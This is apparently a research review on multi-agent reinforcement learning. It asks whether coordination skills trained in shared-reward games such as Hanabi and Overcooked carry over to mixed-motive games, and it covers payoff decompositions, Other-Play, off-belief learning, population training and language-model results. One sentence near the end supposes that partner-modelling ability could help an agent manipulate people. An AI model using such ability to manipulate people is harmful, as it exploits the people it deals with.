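# Do coordination skills learned in common-interest games transfer to mixed-motive settings?

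## Common interests, mixed motives and what counts as transfer

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents act in a shared environment and learn by trial and error from rewards. Much of the research is about coordination, which means fitting actions together when the best choice for one agent depends on what the others do. Researchers often study it in games that give every player the same reward. Two standard examples are Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints, and Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. Because the reward is shared, players have no reason to cheat each other, though they may still misread each other.

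In other settings, interests seldom match so closely. A driver may make room for another car only if that car will move along and not sit in the lane. Countries that agree to share medical supplies come under strong pressure to renege in a crisis. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) give both examples in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and note that problems of trust and commitment arise only where interests partly conflict. It is therefore unclear whether an agent that has learned to work with strangers towards a shared goal will also work well with strangers who want something else. One view is that it will, because predicting a partner is useful whatever the partner wants. Another is that shared rewards leave an agent unprepared for conflict. An intermediate view is that the ability transfers but the willingness to cooperate has to come from somewhere else.

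### Kinds of game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A game with two players and two actions each can be written as a four-cell table. By convention, one player picks the row, the other picks the column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

In a common-interest game all players receive the same reward. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor play one, each choosing whether to keep left or right:

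| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two people walking toward each other can both want exactly the same thing, to get past, and still collide. Keeping left is a convention that works as well as keeping right, but only if both people do it. Dafoe and colleagues define common interest a little more loosely, as any situation where a gain for one player always comes with a gain for the others. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, require a single shared reward, and Hanabi and Overcooked meet that stricter condition.

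A zero-sum game is the opposite case. The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so with two players each can gain only at the other's expense. In matching pennies both players show a coin, and the row player wins if the coins match:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Chess, Go and two-player poker are games of pure conflict, and many of the best-known results in game-playing AI come from such games. Dafoe and colleagues think they get disproportionate attention. If each player ranks the four outcomes of a two-by-two game from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

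Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two hot-dog vendors who must each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other earns $1. If both choose the same place, they split its customers.

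| | Airport | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Both vendors gain from keeping apart, but both want the beach. Going there is the dominant choice for each, meaning that it pays more whatever the other does. So they both go and earn a total of $400, when they could have earned $680. They also have a bargaining problem, because there are several efficient arrangements and the vendors rank them differently.

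A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game of a more particular kind: each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is dominant because it gives a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both see this will defect and get 1 each. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only their own action.

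Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) give a formal test for social dilemmas. In a strict social dilemma, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating always raises the group's total payoff, always lowers their own, and prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The prisoner's dilemma is one, with group totals of 6, 5 and 2 for zero, one and two defectors. In a partial social dilemma, a player is tempted to defect only for some of the other player's choices. An example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the worst outcome for both is that neither swerves. The vendors' game is not a social dilemma of either kind, because meeting at the airport is worse for both vendors than meeting at the beach.

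### Policies, self-play and cross-play

Games like Hanabi last for many moves, so an agent needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing each action based on what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

The other players during training are often copies of the agent itself. This is self-play, and the word also covers tests in which an agent plays with its copies or with the partners it trained with. Cross-play means testing together agents that trained separately. Suppose two separate training runs on the corridor game produce one agent that always keeps left and one that always keeps right. The score of each pairing is then:

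| | Agent from run 1 | Agent from run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent from run 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent from run 2** | 0 | 1 |

The self-play scores, on the diagonal, are perfect, while the cross-play scores, off the diagonal, are zero. Each agent has learned one convention and can't coordinate with an unfamiliar partner who follows the other.

A poor cross-play score in a common-interest game means that the pair failed, but scores in mixed-motive games are harder to interpret. If an agent that always cooperates plays the prisoner's dilemma with one that always defects, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. The cooperator has done as badly as possible, yet the pair's total of 5 is well above the 2 that two defectors would earn. Experimenters therefore have to report each player's score as well as the sum, and say who the partners were.

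### The team part and the conflict part of a game

Common and conflicting interests can be separated exactly, at least for two players. Kalai and Kalai point out that every two-player game is the sum of a team game and a zero-sum game. If A is the table of the row player's payoffs and B is the column player's, both players receive (A + B)/2 in the team game. In the zero-sum game, the row player receives (A − B)/2 and the column player receives the negative of that. This split is unique, because if the payoffs are t + c and t − c, then t must be their average and c half their difference. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) proves the same fact using linear algebra.

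For the prisoner's dilemma, the row player's payoffs divide as follows:

| Row's action, column's action | Whole game | Team part | Conflict part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the team part, cooperating is dominant. Against a cooperator it earns 0.5 more than defecting (3 instead of 2.5), and against a defector it earns 1.5 more (2.5 instead of 1). In the conflict part, defecting is dominant and earns 2.5 more against either opponent. This gain is larger than the loss from defecting in the team part, so defecting is also dominant in the whole game, by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector.

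The team part of the prisoner's dilemma is easy because both players should cooperate and neither has to guess what the other will do. In the vendors' team part, each receives 80 if both go to the airport, 200 if both go to the beach, 220 if the row vendor alone takes the airport, and 340 if the column vendor alone takes it. They have to split up, and it matters who goes where. Skill at coordination would help with that, but it would not settle who should be compensated for standing at the airport. Kalai and Kalai settle this with the conflict part, where the beach is again each vendor's best choice and the row vendor comes out 100 ahead. Their solution gives the row vendor 340 + 100 = $440 and the column vendor 340 − 100 = $240. This is equivalent to the row vendor taking the beach and handing over $160. The vendors must be able to make side payments and binding agreements for this solution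 to apply.

The payoffs of the two parts add, but skills learned separately on each part do not, because a player makes one move that counts in both. An agent that learned only the team part of the prisoner's dilemma would cooperate every time. This is best for the pair, but the agent would score higher by defecting.

### Changing the incentives by degrees

The split suggests a way to turn one kind of game into another without changing the rules. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, did this with a negotiation game by setting each player's reward to its own score plus λ times the other player's score. The incentive weight λ ranges from −1 to 1. At 1 the players have a common interest, at 0 each cares only about its own score, and at −1 the game is pure conflict. In terms of the split, the reward equals (1 + λ) times the team part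 plus (1 − λ) times the conflict part, so raising λ gives more weight to the team part and less to the conflict part.

Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, the row player's reward becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 + 3λ | 5λ |
| **Row defects** | 5 | 1 + λ |

Defecting against a cooperator gains the row player 2 points and costs the partner 3, so cooperating is better once λ exceeds 2/3. Defecting against a defector gains only 1 point and costs the partner 4, so cooperating is better once λ exceeds 1/4. Defecting is therefore dominant below 1/4, where the game remains a prisoner's dilemma or something harsher, and cooperating is dominant above 2/3, where there is no longer a dilemma.

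When λ is between 1/4 and 2/3, neither action is dominant, because each player does better by defecting if the other cooperates and by cooperating if the other defects. At λ = 1/2, cooperating gives a reward of 4.5 if the other player cooperates and 2.5 if the other defects, while defecting gives 5 and 1.5. The game then has the structure of Chicken, with two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects, and each player prefers the one in which it defects. Identical copies of one policy, with nothing to tell them apart, cannot reliably reach either. In the only equilibrium where both players follow the same rule, each cooperates with probability 2/3, so both defect in one game out of nine on average. This coordination problem does not exist at λ = 0 or λ = 1.

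Willis and colleagues derive the upper threshold differently. In their model, players sign a contract to keep a share s of their own reward and pass the rest to the others. They define a game's symmetrical self-interest level as the upper limit of the shares that make cooperation dominant. With two players, keeping s and receiving 1 − s of the partner's reward creates the same incentives as giving the partner's reward a weight of λ = (1 − s)/s. Setting λ to 2/3 gives s = 3/5, so players of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game can keep up to 60% of their own reward before cooperation stops being dominant.

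Their own example has payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a self-interest level of 3/4, which corresponds to λ = 1/3. It behaves differently from the earlier version of the dilemma, although it looks only slightly milder. Whatever the partner does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the partner's by 3. Both thresholds therefore fall at λ = 1/3, so there is no range of λ in which the game is Chicken, and the dominant action switches directly from defecting to cooperating as λ rises past 1/3.

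A change of incentives can therefore change which type of game the agents are in, not just how hard it is to cooperate. An agent trained on the 5, 3, 1, 0 game at λ = 1 would still have the right policy at 0.8. At 0.5 it would have to take turns or break ties, which it never had to do in training, and at 0 it would face a straightforward temptation to defect. An experiment that compares only λ = 1 and λ = 0 gives little evidence about the values in between.

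### Three things that "transfer" can mean

The most demanding sense is direct transfer, in which a trained agent moves from one kind of game to the other without retraining. The cleanest experiment would train an agent at λ = 1, freeze its policy, and have it play the same game at λ = 0 with partners it has never met. The rules should stay the same because an agent moved from Hanabi to a market might fail only because it had not learned how prices work. The experiment also needs two baselines. An agent trained from scratch at λ = 0 would indicate how good a score is possible. An agent trained on the same game at λ = 1, but only with copies of itself, would indicate how much of the score comes from knowing the game and how much from skill with unfamiliar partners.

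Even this experiment can be hard to interpret, because a policy trained by reinforcement learning often receives no information about the reward rule. If the experimenter changes λ, the agent's observations at the start of play stay the same, so it keeps cooperating, earning 3 with a fellow cooperator and 0 with a defector. That might reflect a lack of ability or only the missing information. The same test therefore measures habit in such a policy but something closer to skill in a language model, which can read the new rules in its instructions and adjust its aim.

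Method transfer means that a training method that works in one kind of game also works when used to train new agents in the other kind. To show it, researchers have to train new agents in both kinds of game and check that the method beats a reasonable baseline in each. Liao and colleagues' experiment is of this sort, since they trained separately for each incentive weight. Dafoe and colleagues mention a case that starts from pure conflict. Researchers developed an algorithm called counterfactual regret minimization in work on poker, and others later used it to improve results in mixed-motive games, without reusing any trained agents.

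Methods from common-interest games may not always transfer to mixed-motive settings. Du and colleagues explain that a shared reward makes it hard to tell whose action earned it, and much of the work on teams tries to solve that problem. Individual rewards largely remove it, but mixed-motive games have many equilibria that are bad for the players, and a method for assigning credit within a team may not help agents escape them.

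Correlated ability, the weakest of the three, means that models that are better at one kind of game also tend to be better at the other. Testing for it requires a varied set of models, several games of each kind, and a correction for general ability, because larger and newer models tend to do better at most tasks, including those with no other player. If the correlation remains after this correction, common-interest and mixed-motive games probably draw on some of the same abilities. This would not show that training on one improves the other, since the models might have learned both skills from the same text.

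### From teamwork to representation

The question has become a practical one for language models. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argued that developers would start to train models in teams because several instances working in parallel finish sooner and can solve harder problems. Anthropic's research tool, which runs several copies of its model Claude, outscored a single copy by 90.2% on the company's internal evaluation. At the time, engineers mostly wrote each copy's role into the prompt by hand. Epoch AI expected learned coordination to replace this, as training had replaced other prompting tricks, and that shift has begun. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train its model Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 sub-agents,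 and that the next version runs up to 300. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell systems with parallel agents but have not disclosed whether they train them to coordinate.

A team of this kind normally serves one principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and its members share a goal. The same models also act for principals whose goals differ. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs that mixed two models, the stronger one got $2.68 more on average for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The experiment did not vary how the models were trained, so it is not evidence of transfer in any of the three senses, but it does show copies of one model bargaining against each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems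 in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a further reason for concern. It reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble with peers that have their own goals. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, relays a *Financial Times* report that by October 2026 Anthropic was asking law firms how an agent should press a client's case without disregarding the other party's interests.

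## What agents learn when they train to coordinate with strangers

When researchers test agents with strangers in Hanabi and Overcooked, they change only the partner or the layout and keep the incentive weight λ at 1. These experiments establish what the coordination skills are, and success in them shows that a skill carries over to new partners and sometimes to new layouts. Success doesn't show direct transfer, method transfer or correlated ability, because the players always have the same interests.

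### Hanabi and Overcooked

In Hanabi, two to five players see each other's cards but not their own. The 50-card deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to play each colour in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to give a hint, which identifies all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. The team regains a token when a player discards a card or plays a 5, and loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order. The score is the number of cards played correctly, up to 25, and under the usual rule it falls to zero if the team loses all its lives.

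Hints are scarce, so players benefit when each one conveys more than its literal content. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, give the example of a player whose partner tells them that one of their cards is green. The player now knows the card's colour, which the paper calls grounded information. If the pair also have a convention of naming the colour only of cards that are ready to play, the player can infer from that convention that the card is safe to play.

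*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Overcooked in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, collect the soup with a plate and carry it to a counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and a round lasts 400 steps. Both cooks can usually see the whole kitchen, so they have to coordinate their movements and divide the work without having to deal with hidden information.

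The coordination the cooks need depends on the kitchen layout. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes Coordination Ring, where the cooks must not block each other, and Counter Circuit, where the efficient strategy is to pass onions across a central counter. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) explains that in Forced Coordination, the cooks stand in separate parts of the kitchen and need each other.

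### Why self-play fails with new partners

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, but it works less well when players' interests coincide. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. In a game of pure conflict, training rewards each player for exploiting the other's habits, so both keep meeting new strategies. With a shared reward, once the pair finds a convention that works, neither gains by trying another, so an agent may finish training having met only one way to play.

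A year before their work on off-belief learning, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured how much Hanabi scores fall when agents play with partners they did not train with. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, they trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, a leading self-play method at the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pairing, an agent named a particular colour to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

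That gap is an extreme case, because the 12 agents differed in network design as well as in random seed, which fixes the chance events in a training run. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained ten agents with each of three self-play methods, using different seeds, and found average cross-play scores of 7.70, 13.55 and 14.12. They also measured how often a new partner would have chosen the same action as the agent's training partner. Cross-play scores rose almost linearly with this similarity, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. So self-play agents can work with strangers, but mainly those that act like their training partner.

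Researchers study two versions of the problem. In tests of zero-shot coordination, the new partner usually comes from a separate run of the same training method. The designers may agree on the method in advance, but not on any convention for a particular game. Ad hoc teamwork is a harder test because the partner may have learned in some other way or may be human.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues introduced their remedy with a lever game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score 1 point if they choose the same one. If the levers are identical, the strangers can only pick at random, so they match one time in ten. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, self-play agents avoid it because the other nine are worth more. Each training run settles on one of those nine and scores a perfect 1 in self-play, but two separately trained agents match only about one time in nine, for an average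 of 0.11. If both had chosen the 0.9 lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time.

Other-Play is a change to self-play that leads agents to the 0.9 lever. The designer first supplies the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine levers that pay 1. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies π¹ and π² with the highest expected return, J(π¹, π²). Other-Play applies a random relabelling φ, drawn from the set of symmetries Φ, to the partner's policy and maximises the average:

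π* = arg max E<sub>φ∼Φ</sub> [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

Suppose both players choose the 0.9 lever with probability p. Relabelling never moves that lever, so they meet there with probability p² and earn 0.9. With probability (1 − p)² both choose among the other nine levers, which relabelling shuffles, so they match only one time in nine and earn 1 when they do. Their average return is therefore 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9. This is about 0.11 at p = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at p = 1, so the best policy always chooses the 0.9 lever. That policy scores a tenth less than the best self-play policy, but a stranger can predict its choice. Both players welcome that choice because they receive the same payoff. The problem changes if they prefer different levers.

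In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues gave each agent its own random recolouring of the deck in every training game. One agent's blue card might be the other's red. A private code that depends on blue then stops working, while hints about numbers keep their meaning. The gains were large, and they added to those from a separate training aid, in which the agent also learned to predict whether each of its cards was playable:

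| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play agents also did better with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages include points scored before running out of lives, which happened in 45% of the Other-Play games and 85% of the self-play games.

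Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on breaking a symmetry. One of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works when the colours are swapped. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a simpler example. Two players choose between two levers twice, and see each other's first choice before making the second. If they matched the first time, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. The two rules are equally good under Other-Play's objective, but a player who repeats will never match one who switches. The gains from Other-Play also depend on the rest of the training. When Yu and colleagues added it to their three self-play methods, cross-play scores fell each time, for example from 14.12 to 11.35 with the Simplified Action Decoder.

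### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning controls how an agent interprets its partner's past actions, and it does not need a list of symmetries. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. They share all rewards and penalties. Alice can switch on a light without penalty, take a penalty of 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can guess, for a reward of 10 if he is right and a penalty of 10 if he is wrong, or stop for a reward of 0.5.

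Self-play agents learn to signal with the light because using it carries no penalty. In about half the training runs "on" means cat, and in the others it means dog. Separately trained agents therefore earn either +10 or −10 depending on whether their codes match.

In off-belief learning, training starts from a policy π₀ that acts at random. It then finds a new policy, π₁, that takes the best action at each point if π₀ took all past actions and π₁ will take all future ones. The light now tells Bob nothing about the animal, since a random Alice would switch it on as often for a cat as for a dog, so he would stop and take 0.5. If the barrier is gone, he sees the animal and guesses correctly. Alice expects this, so she compares 0.5 for using the light, 1 for ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 for removing the barrier, and removes the barrier. Her choice depends on the assumption that Bob will follow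 π₁. If she expected him to guess at random whatever he saw, she would have no reason to remove the barrier and would end the game for 1.

Hanabi has too many possible histories for this calculation, so Hu and colleagues approximate it. They first train a network to predict an agent's own cards on the assumption that the partner has moved at random. The predictions therefore take into account the literal content of hints, but not the partner's decision to give them. At each turn in training, the agent samples a possible hand from this network, simulates its own move and the partner's reply as if it held that hand, and learns from the simulated result.

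The procedure can then start again with π₁ in place of the random policy. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner's past moves came from a level-1 agent. If the partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent can infer that the partner probably knows a reason to avoid it. Each level has a single solution once the level below is fixed, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy. In two-player Hanabi they nearly did. Level-1 agents, which use no conventions, scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. Level-4 agents scored 24.10 and 23.76. With a partner trained to imitate human players, level-4 agents scored 16.76 and Other-Play agents scored 8.55.

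Off-belief learning guarantees a single solution in games where players take turns. In a one-shot game with simultaneous moves, such as two people meeting in a corridor, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method becomes ordinary self-play. The designer can restore the guarantee by imposing an artificial order on the moves, but that order may affect the result. Hu and colleagues left games with conflicting interests to future work.

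### Training with many partners

Other-Play and off-belief learning steer agents away from arbitrary conventions, while population training exposes them to many such conventions. In Fictitious Co-Play, the best-known form of population training, the designer trains many pairs by self-play with different seeds and saves copies from the beginning, middle and end of each run, so the collection ranges from weak players to strong ones. A new agent then trains with partners drawn at random from this collection and learns the policy with the highest average team score, known as a best response to the population. Because the agent isn't told which partner it has drawn, it can score higher by watching the partner and adjusting.

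Later methods mostly changed how the population of training partners is formed. Some reward partners for behaving unpredictably, and others look for partners that play well with copies of themselves but badly with others. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) argues that such populations still leave out partners who can adapt. If each training partner keeps to one convention, the new agent learns only to follow its partner's convention, even when the partner could have switched to one that was better for both.

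*ConventionPlay* adds the missing partners in stages. Sriraman and colleagues train a population by self-play and sort the agents into conventions by their cross-play scores. They then train adaptable partners that can each follow only some of the conventions. The final agent trains with both the fixed and the adaptable partners. It can't tell them apart at first, so it learns to try a more valuable convention and give way if the partner doesn't follow. In a repeated game of matching actions, it held out for three to six moves against a partner fixed on the least valuable convention, while most other agents gave way within three.

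Sriraman and colleagues tested the agents on three tasks: the matching game, a game of meeting at landmarks, and a building task with shared tools. When every convention had a different value, the better version of *ConventionPlay* scored 52.6 with adaptable partners in the matching game, compared with 24.0 for Fictitious Co-Play and 48.1 for the strongest rival. In the building task it scored 53.7 and Fictitious Co-Play 14.5, in part because other agents and their partners often waited for each other to commit. The drawback was a slightly lower score with fixed partners. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss at 0 to 5%, although in one version of the building task the agent scored 74 and the best rival 81. These tasks have few conventions, so the results are weaker evidence about a game as intricate as Hanabi.

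### Inferring the partner's type

An agent in ad hoc teamwork can also treat its partner as one of several known types, infer the type from the partner's actions, and play the matching response. Suppose each person in a corridor tends to keep either left or right, and follows that habit nine times out of ten. An agent that starts out considering both types equally likely can be 90% sure that a person keeps left after seeing one step to the left, and about 99% sure after two.

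Overcooked has no predefined list of types, so Ni and colleagues build one from cross-play scores. They train ten pairs of agents and define the similarity of any two pairs as the total score when they swap partners divided by the total when they don't. Two pairs that both keep left in the corridor would have a similarity of 1, while a pair that keeps left and a pair that keeps right would have a similarity of 0. Ni and colleagues use an algorithm to group similar pairs, then they train one specialist agent to work with each group.

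The agent chooses between the specialists using networks trained to predict what a partner is trying to do next, such as fetching an onion or delivering a dish. One network learns from each group and another from all the groups together. During play, the agent compares each group network's predictions with those of the general network and uses the specialist for the group whose predictions are closest. It starts with a random specialist because it has not yet observed its partner. With unfamiliar partners, this system matched or beat a single best-response agent in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited.

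Ni and colleagues gave each partner in this experiment extra random rewards during its own training, a common way to imitate people's biases. The partners therefore had slightly different goals, and one might favour certain actions for their own sake. The specialists still trained for the shared team reward, and the experiment counted only the team's deliveries.

### One partner, many kitchens

Cross-Environment Cooperation varies the task rather than the partner. The agent trains by self-play, as in the method that failed in Hanabi, but starts each round in a new layout. Jha and colleagues first tried this in a small grid game where two agents have to reach different green squares and lose a point for each step. On a single fixed grid, self-play agents learn private rules about who goes up and who goes down. Fictitious Co-Play agents coped better with new partners on that grid but failed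 when the squares moved. Agents that trained with random starting points and targets scored 0.931 with new partners on a grid they had never seen, where a perfectly adaptive player would have scored 0.955.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that places pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random and ensures that the cooks can complete the task. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> kitchens. They kept the five standard layouts out of the generated training set and gave every method the same 3 billion training steps. In cross-play on the standard layouts, agents trained across kitchens outscored agents trained on those layouts. The agents trained across kitchens also did far better on 100 further kitchens, where agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play or by E3T scored zero. E3T is a leading method that adds random actions to the partner's play and trains the agent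 to predict that partner.

The zeros are weak evidence about the value of varied partners, because the agents that scored them had each trained in a single kitchen. The result on the standard layouts is more informative, because the agents trained across kitchens were at a disadvantage there. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent trained in one kitchen learns a sequence of moves, such as going to the third square from the left, while an agent that keeps changing kitchens has to learn what the task requires. They did not test whether varying both partners and kitchens would work even better.

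Eighty people also played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The cross-kitchen agents scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens. But the cross-kitchen agents bumped into people least often, and participants rated them better partners than the E3T agents. Keeping out of the way may be a general habit that helps in most kitchens and with most partners. However, the training varied only the layout, and every kitchen had the same rules and the same shared reward.

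### Where performance stands

Results with different test partners are hard to compare, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, set up a common test for Hanabi. They trained human-like partners on 101,096 two-player games from an online site. The partners first learned to imitate the players and then improved by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from human play, an approach related to the human-regularised search used in Diplomacy. Each method played 1,000 games with these partners, except for the language model DeepSeek-R1, which played 100:

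| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitation of human play | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told them | 5.43 | 0 |

Off-belief learning ranked first without using any human games. Its score was within two points of the 22.76 that the human-like partners averaged when playing with copies of themselves. Other-Play's median score is much higher than its mean, which suggests that many of its games went well and others went very badly. Fictitious Co-Play scored only moderately, although its agent trained with 144 saved partners. All the human games came from players who use one family of conventions, so the ranking might change with people who play differently.

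DeepSeek-R1 played without the Hanabi fine-tuning that some later language models received. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models also struggle in much simpler games. In the cat-and-dog game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice assigned "light on" to cat, while GPT-5.2 as Bob took it to mean dog, each treating its own choice as the natural one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the barrier, as an agent trained with off-belief learning would. Greater general ability did not reliably help, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2.

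A written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to remove the barrier consistently. It also reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. But when players had time to establish a convention during the game, the instruction made them too cautious to do so.

### The skills and their assumptions

The methods teach different skills, but in all of them the agent learns from a reward that it shares with its partner. Each method therefore includes an assumption about the partner's goals:

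| Method | Skill it teaches | What it assumes about the partner's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | Choosing options that a stranger can identify without an arbitrary agreement | The partner receives the same reward and looks for the same option |
| Off-belief learning | Relying on facts, and paying to reveal them when they help | The partner will use those facts to raise the shared reward; from level 2, its past moves also served that reward |
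| Fictitious Co-Play and similar population methods | Adjusting to a partner's habits and level of skill | The partner pursues the team's reward, however badly it plays |
| *ConventionPlay* | Testing whether a partner can adapt, then leading or following | A convention that is better for the agent is equally good for the partner |
| Type inference, as used by Ni and colleagues | Recognising a partner's strategy and choosing a suitable response | The partner resembles a known type; it may have biases, but the best response is whatever raises the team's score |
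| Cross-Environment Cooperation | Understanding the task well enough to work in new places, and keeping out of the partner's way | The partner has the same reward as the agent in every environment |

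## The view that coordination skills are general

An agent that plays Hanabi well with strangers has to work out what they know, what they intend and how they will respond. On the most optimistic view of transfer, the agent can use those abilities with anyone, whatever the incentives. For example, a driver who can tell from a slight drift that another car is about to change lanes can either make room or close the gap.

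### The argument from partner modelling

To choose well in a game with other players, an agent needs a forecast of what they will do and a value for each outcome. Write P(b) for the probability that the partner takes action b, and u(a, b) for the agent's reward if it takes action a and the partner takes b. The best action a is the one with the highest expected reward:

Σ<sub>b</sub> P(b) u(a, b)

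Changing the incentive weight λ changes u. It may also change how the partner behaves, but the agent can learn the new behavior as it did before, by watching the partner, comparing it with other partners it has met and updating the forecast.

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 illustrates how much forecasting a partner's action can raise an agent's reward. At λ = 1/2, a player does better by cooperating if the partner's probability of cooperating is below 2/3, and by defecting if it is higher. Suppose half of all partners cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. An agent that can't tell them apart does best by always cooperating, for an average reward of 3.6. If it can tell them apart, it can raise its average to about 3.8 by defecting against the frequent cooperators and cooperating with the rest.

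At λ = 0, the forecast doesn't help the agent in a single round, because defecting is dominant. It helps again if the players meet repeatedly and the partner may return a favour. So the argument is strongest for repeated dilemmas, bargaining and games like Chicken, where the best action depends on what the other player does. The argument also concerns only the agent's own reward. In the example, the better-informed agent gains by defecting against generous partners, and the pair's combined score in those games falls from 5.9 to 4.7.

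Hanabi is popular among researchers largely because they hope it tests this kind of reasoning. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed the game as a challenge for AI research in 2020. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, cite them for the view that it is a major test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and intend. Ramesh and colleagues add that the same ability could in principle help an agent to manipulate people, which fits the view that it is not tied to shared goals.

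Jha and colleagues aimed more directly at general cooperative skill by training agents in many Overcooked kitchens, but the agents always shared a reward. An agent trained this way may learn to infer a partner's plans without ever having to infer the partner's goals, and the argument that coordination skills are general depends on agents learning to do both.

### From Hanabi to a guessing game

Ramesh and colleagues had 17 language models play Hanabi and found them less dependent on familiar partners than earlier self-play agents. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. When one Grok 3 Mini joined a team of o4-minis, the score was between those two averages.

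They also built a training set of 560 games in which a language model rated the possible moves. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters, on about 6,000 examples from games played by OpenAI's o3. Training raised its average score from just under 5 to just over 12 out of 25 when the prompt included the deductions that players could make from past hints.

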